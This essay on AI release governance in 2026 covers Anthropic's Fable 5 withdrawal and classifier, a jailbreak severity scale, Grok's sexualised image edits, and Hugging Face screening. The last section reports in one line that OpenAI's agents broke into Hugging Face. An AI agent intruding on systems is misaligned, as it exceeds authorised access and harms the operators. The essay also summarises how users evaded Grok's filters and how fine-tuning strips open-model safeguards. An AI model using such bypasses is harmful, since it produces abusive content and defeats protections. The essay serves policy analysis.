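Anthropic repaired Fable 5 by training another safety classifier to recognise the behaviour described in Amazon's report. When the classifier blocks a request, the user receives a notice and the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest Fable 5 may give information too vague to help an attacker.

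That figure applies to one technique and is weak evidence about others. It may also overstate the protection against someone who keeps trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, there would be a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. Real attempts are not independent, and repeated blocks should attract attention from Anthropic's monitors, so the true risk could be much lower.

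Researchers from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's main unit for testing AI models, tested the safeguards before and after the change. Anthropic, but not CAISI, has publicly reported that the researchers considered both versions "extraordinarily strong". If that report is accurate, the government's own testers thought highly of the safeguards that other officials had judged inadequate.

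The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests, especially in routine coding and debugging. Users had already complained that Fable 5 was too restrictive, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless but resemble dangerous ones. It calls this a "safety margin" and had made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

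Even an accurate classifier raises many false alarms when harmful requests are rare. Suppose users send 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. A classifier that catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones raises 99 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, so only about one alarm in a hundred is genuine.

| Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests flagged | True alarms | False alarms | Harmful requests missed |
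|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 99% | 1% | 99 | 9,999 | 1 |
| 99% | 0.1% | 99 | 1,000 | 1 |

A developer might move from the first row to the second by widening the safety margin of the same classifier, which catches nine more harmful requests but adds about 9,000 false alarms. Reaching the third row requires a better classifier. The rates are invented for the example because Anthropic did not give Fable 5's false-alarm rate when it announced the repair. Without that rate, outsiders cannot judge how many false alarms the extra protection causes.

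Blocking the reported technique also hurts people who defend software. Moussouris argued that nobody could stop it without making models worse at finding bugs and testing patches. Anthropic seems to agree in part, since it described the blocked behaviour as routine defensive work. It apparently accepted a less useful product to prevent something it considered nearly harmless, which is understandable when the government controls whether the product can return.

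### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

Part of the trouble in June was that the company and the government had no shared way to describe how bad a jailbreak was. At the start of July Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It runs from CJS-0, for a finding that is merely informative, to CJS-4, for a critical one. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four criteria:

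- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available, including weaker AI models.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort and skill an attacker who knows the technique needs to turn it into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could learn the technique in the first place.

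They add up the scores to get a provisional level. They can raise this level if the formula seems to understate the danger, but cannot lower it. If the capability gain is zero, they stop there and class the jailbreak as CJS-0.

Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw just before that would have been serious, because no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

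By this logic, the Amazon finding would probably score zero or close to it, if Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right. The scale therefore supports Anthropic's position in the dispute that led to it. The emphasis on what a jailbreak adds is still sensible, but the score depends heavily on which other models the assessor tries and how thoroughly the assessor tests the jailbroken one. A developer that scores its own jailbreaks makes both choices. Standards could also fall as the whole industry advances, because a jailbreak that many models allow adds nothing to what attackers can already do, however dangerous that is.

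CNAS had suggested a similar scale on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline. It also has four criteria: how widely a jailbreak works, whether it keeps working during long tasks, how dangerous the results are and how many people could reproduce it. The main difference is that CNAS wants CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA) to reproduce each reported jailbreak, try variants and test it on other companies' models. Such testing would have addressed the main gap in the evidence about Fable 5. It would also take the scoring away from the developer, but the public would then depend on agencies that may not publish their results.

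### The June order and CAISI's silence

The government had begun to set up a formal process a week before Anthropic released Fable 5. In *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of 2 June, President Trump gave officials 60 days to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities, with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". They had the same 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to such models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. Developers and officials would choose those partners together.

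An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The final order states that its section on frontier models does not authorise a mandatory licence or permit for releasing an AI model. It also creates no rights enforceable against the government in court, so a developer could not use it to demand a decision within 30 days.

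Ten days later the government removed Fable 5 under its export-control powers, which the order does not change. A developer that declines to join the voluntary framework can therefore still be compelled under export controls. The law firm Ropes & Gray made a similar point in the subtitle of *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), describing the framework as voluntary "with mandatory implications".

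The order puts the director of the NSA in charge of deciding which models are covered. It does not mention CAISI, although officials must consult the standards agency that houses it. CAISI began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and has no permanent basis in law. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 assessments and had agreements with Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI to test models before release, according to Tom's Hardware (*Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*). It had also lost a new director, Collin Burns, after four days in the job. White House officials were reportedly worried about his ties to Anthropic, his former employer.

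CAISI used to share some of its findings with the public. In the week Anthropic released Fable 5, the Wall Street Journal reported that the administration had told CAISI to stop, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to ask about these reports (Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026)). If the reports are correct, the change came just before the public most needed a neutral account. CAISI had tested the safeguards at the centre of a national dispute, and one of the parties to that dispute announced CAISI's opinion.

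### The unpublished framework

The White House said it had finished the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August, officials went through the framework with a selected group of companies, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that they did not intend to publish it. The Next Web's *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* adds that officials largely left out smaller and open-source developers.

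People briefed on the meetings leaked some details to Axios, whose *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but not open models. It apparently doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art", so a developer who read it could still be unsure whether its next model was covered.

There are good reasons to keep some of this secret, since developers could train their models to do well or badly on a published test, and details of hacking tests could help attackers. These reasons apply much less to the rules around the tests. The order classifies the testing process but does not say the framework is classified. A White House official seemed to accept this distinction, telling Axios that being unclassified did not mean the administration would "broadcast them to everyone".

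Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the White House's decision not to publish its AI model evaluation framework "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology (Forlini, 2026). On the same day, five Democratic senators wrote to the administration about its "unpredictable oversight" (Office of Senator Warner, 2026). They called for a process set out in law, according to MeriTalk. Anthropic likewise said in June that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent statutory process based on technical facts.

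In September more than two dozen organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework, Semafor reported. The advocacy group Protect Democracy had already sued four government bodies under the Freedom of Information Act on 1 September, seeking records of the framework, the companies taking part and the legal authority behind it, according to *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September, and there was no sign of its release by early December.

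### Licensing without stated rules

Dean W. Ball, a former White House adviser who contributed to the administration's AI strategy, argues in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that the June order created a licensing system in practice, and that nobody, including the administration, knows the conditions for a licence. Ball states that the article does not represent the views of OpenAI, which suggests he has a connection with the company. OpenAI had a stake because the government had apparently asked it to limit GPT-5.6 to a small set of US companies.

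Ball expected the government to refuse every general release of a model at the level of Mythos until the government had a safety standard. This was too pessimistic, since Fable 5 came back on 1 July and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 9 July, both before the White House had finished its framework. His point about unknown conditions is harder to answer, because the two companies got permission after weeks of private talks, and a third company could not learn from these what it would have to do. Delay is also expensive because, according to Ball, developers recover much of a model's cost in the first few months after release.

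Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that generally opposes regulation, criticizes the secrecy of the process in Homeland Security Newswire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*. He warns that people may suspect an approved company of having political friends and a rejected one of having enemies. He also asks whether a developer could still be liable for harm if the government had approved its model on the basis of a false safety claim.

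Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is an obvious reason to suspect a political motive. In March the Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to loosen its models' limits on autonomous weapons, and the two sides were still in court when the government ordered the withdrawal of Fable 5. No public evidence shows that the dispute caused the withdrawal, and the limits on GPT-5.6 suggest that officials were worried about powerful models in general. But because the order gave no specific reasons, outsiders cannot rule out a political motive, and the administration cannot easily disprove one.

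"Licensing" seems a fair description for models at the level of Mythos. An official told Axios that any such model would need to go through the administration, and one person familiar with the matter said that companies would not dare to defy it. The term fits weaker models poorly, since the government has not publicly blocked any. An ordinary licensing system would also give applicants published criteria, written reasons and a right of appeal, none of which Anthropic had in June.

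In Bovens's terms, the government was a forum with power over Anthropic. It questioned the company, judged its answers and imposed a consequence within a day. Officials are themselves accountable to Congress and the courts, but have so far explained little. The lawsuit may be the most promising way to get more information, because a judge can order an agency to release unclassified records, whereas senators in the minority can usually only request them.

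Later measures have not filled the gap. Companies signed a voluntary accord on their own controls in September, and in October the president set up a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). That report is due around the start of February 2027. In November the Commerce Department rewrote its export rules for advanced chips. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the new rule also removed a Biden-era control on model weights that the Trump administration had said it would not enforce. Developers therefore have one fewer published rule to help them judge when the department might restrict a model again.

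## Grok on X, with one owner of the data, the model and the platform

Elon Musk controls both the social network X and xAI, the company that develops the chatbot Grok. xAI trains Grok on posts from X, whose users can call on the chatbot from within the network. The two companies merged in 2025 and later joined Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, and xAI has since become SpaceXAI. Around the end of 2025, X users found that Grok would alter photographs on request to make people appear undressed, and would post the results publicly.

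X was part of the same company as Grok's developer, unlike Amazon, which took its concerns about Anthropic's Fable 5 to the government. An independent network could have asked for test results before adding an image tool, tried it on a few users first, or removed it after complaints. But it might also have welcomed the attention.

In January 2026, X was switching to a recommender system based on Grok, so xAI's technology would help decide which posts people see as well as run the chatbot. Few people inside xAI seem to have been in a position to object. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites a Washington Post report, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

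### The edit button and its restrictions

Just before Christmas, Grok gained an "edit image" button that let users alter any picture on X with a few words, according to an AFP report in Antena 3's *UE interzice aplicațiile care „dezbracă” oameni*. Requests surged on 31 December, after Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini (The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok*).

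The company first held users responsible, and Musk promised "consequences" for anyone who made illegal content with the tool. On 8 or 9 January (accounts differ), X limited image generation to paying subscribers, which reduced the number of people who could misuse it but did not remove the function. Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month according to research* reports that X announced on 14 January that Grok would no longer edit images of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. X said it had "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation, and that it removed such material and reported accounts to the police where necessary.

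The restrictions only partly worked. Reuters found that Grok still produced sexualised images of people after users said the subjects did not consent, according to *UK regulator reviews X’s compliance as Grok faces new restrictions* (2026). In June, WIRED found dozens of sexualised images and videos made with Grok, some of them photorealistic and of famous women. Users got round the filters by describing intimate scenes indirectly, according to InternetUA's summary of the investigation, *Grok створює сексуалізовані діпфейки попри обіцянки xAI* (2026). Some of the material disappeared after WIRED asked about it.

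### Counting the images

The most widely quoted estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group that studies online abuse. CCDH sampled 20,000 of the about 4.6 million images Grok made on X in the 11 days from 29 December to 8 January, and sorted them using AI-assisted analysis. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports CCDH's main finding that 12,995 of the sampled images, or 65%, were sexualised, which scales up to an estimated 3,002,712 of all the images. The sample also contained 101 sexualised images that appeared to show children, which scales up to an estimated 23,338, or one every 41 seconds.

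If the sample was random, chance could have shifted the estimate of three million by only about 1% either way. The estimate for children rests on far fewer images, so its range is wider, from about 19,000 to 28,000. Errors in judging a person's age, or what counts as sexualised, could affect the estimates more than chance does. CCDH cautioned that it had not examined the prompts or the original photographs and had not determined consent (Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*). Some of the three million images may therefore show consenting adults or people who do not exist.

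Using a narrower count, The New York Times (2026) conservatively estimated that at least 41% of Grok's posts, or 1.8 million, most likely contained sexualised images of women. The two estimates use different definitions, but both are well over a million in under two weeks. A third study, by the research group AI Forensics, examined 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from 25 December to 1 January. Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* (2026) reports that over half contained people in "minimal attire", and that 2% of those people appeared to be 18 or younger.

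Musk said he was aware of "literally zero" naked underage images from Grok. This does not contradict CCDH, because he was referring only to nudity, while the complaint was about sexualised images of children more generally. CCDH's examples included a schoolgirl's selfie edited to put her in a bikini. Vergnolle overstates CCDH's finding when she writes of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material. CCDH's number is a central estimate rather than a minimum, and a court might not find every image it covers illegal.

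X was slow to remove the images. On 15 January, 29 of the 101 images of children were still accessible. Even after X removed posts, their images stayed available at their direct addresses, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

Outsiders could make these counts because Grok posted its answers publicly on X. They could not have counted the images that people generated privately in the separate Grok app. X is also hard to study, and in December 2025 the European Commission fined it €120 million, partly for restricting researchers' access to data.

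### Eleven months of official responses

Complaints began before the surge, but 31 December is the clearest starting point for measuring how long each authority took.

| Date | Step | Days since 31 December | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 January 2026 | Ofcom, the UK media regulator, asks X to explain itself by 9 January | 5 | A request for information |
| 5–11 January | The European Commission orders X to keep its Grok documents until the end of 2026 | 5–11 | Binding, but only on records |
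| 12 January | Ofcom opens an investigation | 12 | Requires no change to Grok |
| 16 January | California's attorney general tells xAI to stop | 16 | A demand backed by the threat of a lawsuit |
| By 19 January | Malaysia and Indonesia impose blocks | 19 at most | Binding in those countries |
| 26 January | The Commission opens a formal case | 26 | Requires no change to Grok |
| By 23 November | Two US attorneys general sue | 327 at most | Depends on the courts |
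| 2 December | An EU ban on AI-generated intimate imagery applies | 336 | Binding across the EU |

Apart from the national blocks, no government issued a binding order against the image tool before X restricted it on 14 January. Official pressure may still have had an effect, since the first restriction came three or four days after Ofcom's message.

Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in serious cases can ask a court to have a site blocked (Mann (2026), in *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*). It has used neither power over Grok. In an update on 14 October, Ofcom had still not decided whether X broke the law. If it finds reasonable grounds to believe it did, it must send X a provisional view and hear its reply before making a final decision. During the investigation, Ofcom also discovered that X was showing some age-restricted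 pornography to users who had not proved they were adults, and X changed its service.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, gave xAI five days to confirm what it was doing to stop the creation and distribution of these images. His office's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* also points to "spicy mode", a setting for explicit content that xAI had used in its marketing. This suggests that some of the risk came from a product choice, not only from a failed filter. The November lawsuits made a similar allegation, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk's Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026). SpaceX had told prospective investors in May it had set aside $530 million for pending legal claims, including some about Grok.

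The Commission's case was still open in early December. In July it accepted X's proposed remedies for the violations behind the €120 million fine (Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026)), but those remedies covered paid verification badges, advertising and researchers' access to data. inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien* reports that the Commission has fined only three companies under the Digital Services Act (DSA), its main law on large platforms. The Commission tells critics of its pace that its decisions have to survive in court and that its aim is better services, not fines. That is a fair reason to take care over a final decision, but it does little to help someone whose altered photograph is spreading now.

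### Apple's private threat

Apple and Google were the only large companies outside Musk's control that stood between Grok's phone apps and most users. Three US senators wrote to both companies about the apps. Apple's reply, which NBC News later obtained, shows that it had intervened privately in January.

Apple had found that both X and Grok broke its rules, and told their developers to plan better moderation, according to 9to5Mac. It rejected an update to the Grok app because the changes did not go far enough. It then decided that X had "substantially resolved its violations" but Grok had not, and warned that it could remove Grok from the App Store, according to the letter, excerpted in iDrop News' *The Grok-Apple Standoff*. Apple approved a later version (The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store*). Google has not published a reply to the senators.

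This was the closest thing to the missing check by an independent distributor. Apple could act within weeks, without proving that anyone had broken the law, and its rules applied to both X and the separate Grok app. But it had no control over either service's website. It also decided in secret, so outsiders couldn't judge whether its standard was too lenient or whether it would treat a smaller developer the same way. WIRED's findings in June suggest that Apple's approval was weak evidence that xAI had solved the problem.

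### What platform law reaches

The UK's Online Safety Act and the DSA regulate services where people share or find content. UK law treats an AI-generated image that a user shares on a social network the same as any other post, as Mondaq's *Ofcom's Investigations Into AI Platforms* (2026) explains. X must therefore assess the risk of illegal images, take proportionate steps to keep people from seeing them and remove them quickly once it knows about them.

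Ofcom said that gaps in the Act's treatment of chatbots prevented it from investigating the creation of illegal images in the separate Grok app. It still persuaded the company to stop UK users from generating images of real people in bikinis and, later, pornographic images. These restrictions may protect people as well as an order would, but Ofcom would find them harder to enforce if the company changed its mind.

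Both laws apply to one part of the release decision, the choice to add a new function to a platform. In the UK, X must update its risk assessment before it makes a significant change. Under the DSA, X must send the Commission a report before it deploys a function with a critical impact on its risks. The Commission is investigating whether X failed to do this for Grok (Nairametrics' *EU launches new investigation into X over sexual deepfakes* (2026)). A company that files every required report can still launch without waiting for the regulator's approval.

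X also decided what its reports covered. It has published three annual risk reports under the DSA, and Vergnolle found that none assessed Grok. One report rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She argues that X had to include Grok because it is either part of X's service or a related system. Her reading seems right for a chatbot that posts on X from its own account, but the Commission has not yet ruled on it. If X's choice stands, other platforms could also leave risky AI features out of their reports.

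Neither law governs what xAI trains Grok on, how it tests the model before offering it to a platform, or whether it releases the model elsewhere. For example, a lawsuit accuses xAI of training on child sexual abuse material. If that is true, the failure happened well before anyone shared an image. Other laws can apply to these earlier stages of development. Canada's privacy commissioner has taken the preliminary view that xAI may have broken federal privacy law by not building in adequate safeguards from the start.

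### The EU ban on intimate imagery

The EU responded to the Grok affair by amending its AI Act to ban AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or sexual or intimate content without the consent of the people shown. EU lawmakers provisionally agreed on the ban in May, and it has applied since 2 December 2026. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026) lists the main cases: a company may not put a system on the EU market for the purpose of creating such content, or without reasonable measures to prevent it. The ban also applies to those who use the systems.

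The rule on reasonable measures matters most for a general chatbot like Grok, which has many lawful uses. It makes safeguards a condition of release, whether or not the developer owns a platform. Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples of such safeguards. It is still unclear how good the safeguards must be. An obvious test case would be a filter that stops direct requests but misses indirect ones like those WIRED described. The Commission has published draft guidelines and will take comments until 8 January 2027.

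National authorities will enforce the ban along with the EU's AI Office, which has separate powers over general-purpose models. In June one national regulator complained that nobody had yet settled how to divide the work, according to Tech Policy Press' *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers But Enforcement Remains Unclear*. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. People can complain to the authorities or go directly to court.

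On the first day of the ban, the Commission used the DSA to ask Google, Apple and Meta how they keep "nudification" apps off their services (The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026)). The questions covered Google's and Apple's app stores and Google Search. Apple may now have to explain to a regulator the kind of decision it made privately in January.

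Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another rule when it had not finished enforcing the DSA against X. Her complaint about enforcement is reasonable, but the DSA applies to AI tools inside a covered platform, as Grok was, and not to standalone nudification apps.

### Musk's objection and free expression

Musk responded to Ofcom's investigation by accusing the UK of looking for an excuse to censor. Ofcom says it judges a platform's precautions and does not tell platforms which posts to remove. The US administration has also pressed Europe to enforce the DSA less strictly.

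xAI's early argument that users are responsible for what they make has some merit, since the people who typed these requests knew what they were asking for. But companies that sell photo-editing software do not produce each picture themselves and publish it from their own account, as Grok did on X.

Free expression is a stronger objection to broad restrictions. Musk has said Grok may allow nudity at the level of an R-rated film. This is defensible for invented adults, but for real people it depends on consent, which a filter cannot detect from a photograph. X therefore blocked revealing edits of all real people, including those who would have agreed, such as Musk with his bikini picture. The restrictions may also limit political satire, because AI Forensics identified more than 350 public figures in Grok's images, about a third of them political. These losses seem small compared with the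 harm to people who never agreed to appear.

National blocks are harder to defend on these grounds. Accounts differ on what Malaysia and Indonesia blocked. CalMatters' *California orders Elon Musk’s AI company to immediately stop sharing sexual deepfakes* (2026) refers to bans on X, while The Hans India's *California orders xAI to halt Grok’s non-consensual sexual deepfakes* reports that they blocked the Grok app. Blocking the app removes an image generator that people can replace. A ban on X would also cut off millions of users who had never used Grok. Because the two services are closely integrated, it is harder for a government to block one without the other.

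## Hugging Face, Nvidia and screening where model weights are distributed

Apple had some power over Grok because people downloaded the app from its store. For open weights, the closest thing to an app store is a model repository, a website where developers upload model files and other people find, compare and download them. Hugging Face runs one of the largest. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, agreed in September 2026 to buy the company. According to Nvidia's figures in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia acquires Hugging Face for $12.93 billion*, users have uploaded more than 3 million models to the site, and more than 200,000 companies use it.

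A repository is a useful place to screen models because it can act before thousands of people have copies. But Hugging Face's published checks mostly protect the person who downloads a file, and do much less to protect anyone that person might harm with the model.

### What Hugging Face checks

A model file can contain malicious code that runs when someone loads it. Many developers save models as pickle files, which contain instructions for rebuilding the model in Python, and an attacker can add instructions that run a malicious program. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* explains that the site's scanner reads the instructions without running them, lists the functions they import and highlights suspicious ones. It warns that scanning is "not 100% foolproof" and leaves users responsible for checking whether a file is safe. Developers can avoid the problem by using safetensors, a simpler format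 that stores the weights without executable code.

Hugging Face also scans every file for malware each time someone uploads a change. According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, users see a warning if a file is unsafe, and the company advises the owner to remove it. Outside security firms also provide scan results, including VirusTotal (2025), which joined in October 2025. Another of these firms, Protect AI, reported in *4M Models Scanned* that it had scanned 4.47 million model versions by April 2025 and found 352,000 issues in 51,700 models. Some of these issues may be harmless, since code inside model weights is not always malicious, according to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner*.

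Authors on Hugging Face can require people to request access before downloading a model. According to Hugging Face's *Gated models*, the site by default approves every request once the user agrees to share a username and email address. An author who switches to manual approval can ask about a user's employer or plans and reject requests. Either way, the author sets the conditions and Hugging Face does not vet applicants. The author can also block someone later, but that person keeps any files already downloaded.

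Hugging Face's rules for uploads include a duty to take "appropriate steps to minimise the risk" that others could use an upload to generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material, according to *Hugging Face Content Policy* from ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms. The policy also bans non-consensual sexual content and content that "attempts to transmit or generate malicious code", according to ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*. The rule on malicious code is hard to apply to a general model, because almost any good coding model can write malware if a user gets past its safeguards.

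Hugging Face can remove content that breaks its rules or suspend the uploader's account. It relies partly on users to find such content. According to Hugging Face's *Moderation*, reporting a comment alerts the company's moderators, while reporting a whole repository opens a public discussion. Public reports let outsiders see what people have complained about, but they could also advertise a harmful model to people who want it.

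| Check | What it examines | Usual result |
|---|---|---|
| Malware and pickle scans | Dangerous code in files | A warning to users |
| Access requests | The person who wants the model | Automatic approval, or a decision by the author |
| Content rules | Whether an upload or its owner broke the policy | Possible removal or suspension |
| Reports | A user's complaint | A public discussion about the repository |

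None of these checks tests what a model can do. Hugging Face hosts leaderboards that compare models' abilities, but a developer can upload a model without submitting it to one. Testing every model would be impractical, since a machine that spent an hour on each of 3 million models would need more than 340 years. Hugging Face could still test a small number of the most capable or popular ones.

### Deepfake models and missing documentation

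A model can pass every malware scan and still be made for abuse. In 2025, 404 Media reported in *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* that Hugging Face was hosting about 5,000 models that imitated real people without their consent. The models came from Civitai, another repository, which had banned them in May under pressure from payment processors. Civitai promised the original uploaders a short period before removal, and its users organised on Discord to save the models and upload them elsewhere. Advance notice is fair to someone who has broken no rule, but here it also helped people get around the ban.

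Hugging Face's policy prohibits non-consensual sexual content, but some prolific uploaders still had their accounts when Transformer published *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*. Hugging Face told the outlet that its team was always working to identify content that broke its guidelines, and encouraged people to report it. Relying on reports leaves much of the work to outsiders, including victims who may not know that a model of them exists. The *Hugging Face* guide from Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, also mentions both the malware scans and reports of models that can generate non-consensual material.

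Model cards, the descriptions that accompany models, rarely documented risks in a 2024 study of Hugging Face. In *Responsible AI in Open Ecosystems*, Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues (2024) collected 700,072 openly accessible repositories from the site in June 2024 and identified 456,545 that seemed ready to use. Of these, 15.9% documented evaluation and 2.2%, or about 10,000, documented risks. The site has since grown more than fourfold, so the shares may be quite different now.

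In a smaller sample of 7,903 models, developers who reported evaluations were also more likely to document risks, even after the researchers controlled for other project characteristics. Testing may make developers notice problems, or careful developers may do both. But among 789 models on Hugging Face's most popular leaderboard, those with higher scores were less likely to have risk documentation. Leaderboards reward performance, so developers gain nothing on them by describing a model's weaknesses.

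These percentages count all projects equally, including amateur experiments that few people will use. A missing risk section matters much more for a powerful model with millions of downloads. The study also measured whether documentation existed, which is weak evidence of its quality.

### WizardLM-2 and the copies Microsoft could not recall

In April 2024, Microsoft researchers published WizardLM-2, a family of open-weight language models, and took it down a few hours later because they had missed a required test for toxicity (offensive or harmful output). By then, several people had downloaded the model and uploaded it again to Hugging Face and GitHub, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test*.

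Microsoft's Deployment Safety Board should have prevented this, because it had to approve every model before publication, according to an employee cited in Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers* (2024). Once other people had copies, Microsoft could only stop distributing its own. The model may have been safe despite the missed test, and Microsoft might have approved it unchanged.

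Commercial hosting made the withdrawal even less effective. The cloud company OctoAI was already offering one version on its servers as "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned" when Microsoft withdrew it. OctoAI then published its own toxicity results in *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B*. A host can therefore run a test that the developer skipped, though OctoAI did so after it had started offering the model.

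A repository can find exact copies by comparing the files' hashes. This works poorly against someone who wants to avoid detection, because any small change to a file changes its hash. Even a perfect search of Hugging Face would miss copies on private computers and other sites.

The same openness lets people remove a model's safeguards. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, explain that a small number of harmful training examples can undo a model's safety training, and that an attacker can get the model to generate those examples. The attacker can then publish the altered version for people who lack the skill to make one. Safeguards can also weaken by accident when someone fine-tunes a model or trains it further on ordinary data.

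Tse and colleagues conclude that developers should treat an open model as too risky at a lower level of ability than a hosted one. They also want developers to judge an open model by the worst that a well-resourced group could make it do, since its behaviour may change after release. This standard is stricter than a system card that describes a model with its safeguards in place. The stricter standard seems justified because an open release is permanent.

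Filtering dangerous material out of the training data may be more durable, because a user cannot reactivate knowledge that the model never acquired. In experiments that Tse and colleagues cite, models trained on filtered data resisted harmful fine-tuning much better and did no worse on unrelated tasks. But a user can still supply the missing information in a prompt or through a search tool.

### Nvidia's purchase and two separate concerns

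Nvidia announced on 3 September 2026 that it would pay about $12.93 billion for Hugging Face. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Edges Down On DOJ Interest* breaks this down into roughly $11.9 billion for investors and up to about $1 billion in shares to retain employees. The deal had not closed when the Justice Department's questions became public in late October. Nvidia expected to complete it in the first half of 2027.

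Nvidia has published more than 500 models and 250 datasets on Hugging Face. If it buys Hugging Face, it would own the site where people compare its models with those of its rivals. Nvidia has also invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and several developers of open models. Hugging Face sells tools to organisations working on proprietary AI, including chipmakers, according to UA.News' *US DOJ reviews Nvidia’s $12.9bn Hugging Face deal*. Some of Nvidia's competitors may therefore have to trust it with unreleased work or move elsewhere.

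Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promised that Hugging Face would continue to support models from every developer and run on different clouds and chips, and that users would not need Nvidia hardware. Social media users replied that Nvidia could keep these promises and still make models run fastest on its own chips (The Indian Express, 2026). Nvidia made a similar commitment to keep software open after its December 2025 purchase of SchedMD, whose programs help run supercomputers.

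Justice Department officials have asked whether buying Hugging Face would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI", two unnamed people told Reuters (*Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*, NDTV). They are also examining how Nvidia could use the site to harm rivals, according to Mint. Such questions are routine in a merger review and may lead to nothing. In its wider investigation of Nvidia, the department has explored whether the company offered more AI chips to customers who also bought its networking equipment. Earlier competition inquiries into Nvidia in several countries had largely stalled by the end of 2025, according to *Nvidia is Building a Shield of Concentrated Power* (Kirkwood, 2025).

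All of this concerns competition. Misuse can also harm people outside the market, such as a woman whose face someone has used to train a deepfake model, or a hospital that a criminal attacks with an altered open model. The Justice Department could require Nvidia to treat every chipmaker equally without improving the screening of uploads. Nvidia could also screen models well and still rank its own highest in search results.

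The two concerns can also conflict. To reduce misuse, the owner of a repository needs the power to restrict models, but it can use the same power against competitors. According to ConductAtlas, Hugging Face's policy already allows it to "unrank" content, which might make a model harder to find without deleting it. If Nvidia unranked a rival's model on safety grounds, outsiders would need to see its reasons and how it had treated similar models of its own.

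### Whether Nvidia would screen better or protect its own models

Nvidia says its infrastructure and engineers can improve safety and model evaluation at Hugging Face. Money would help, since testing a large model requires expensive chips, which Nvidia makes. Better security would also be valuable, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

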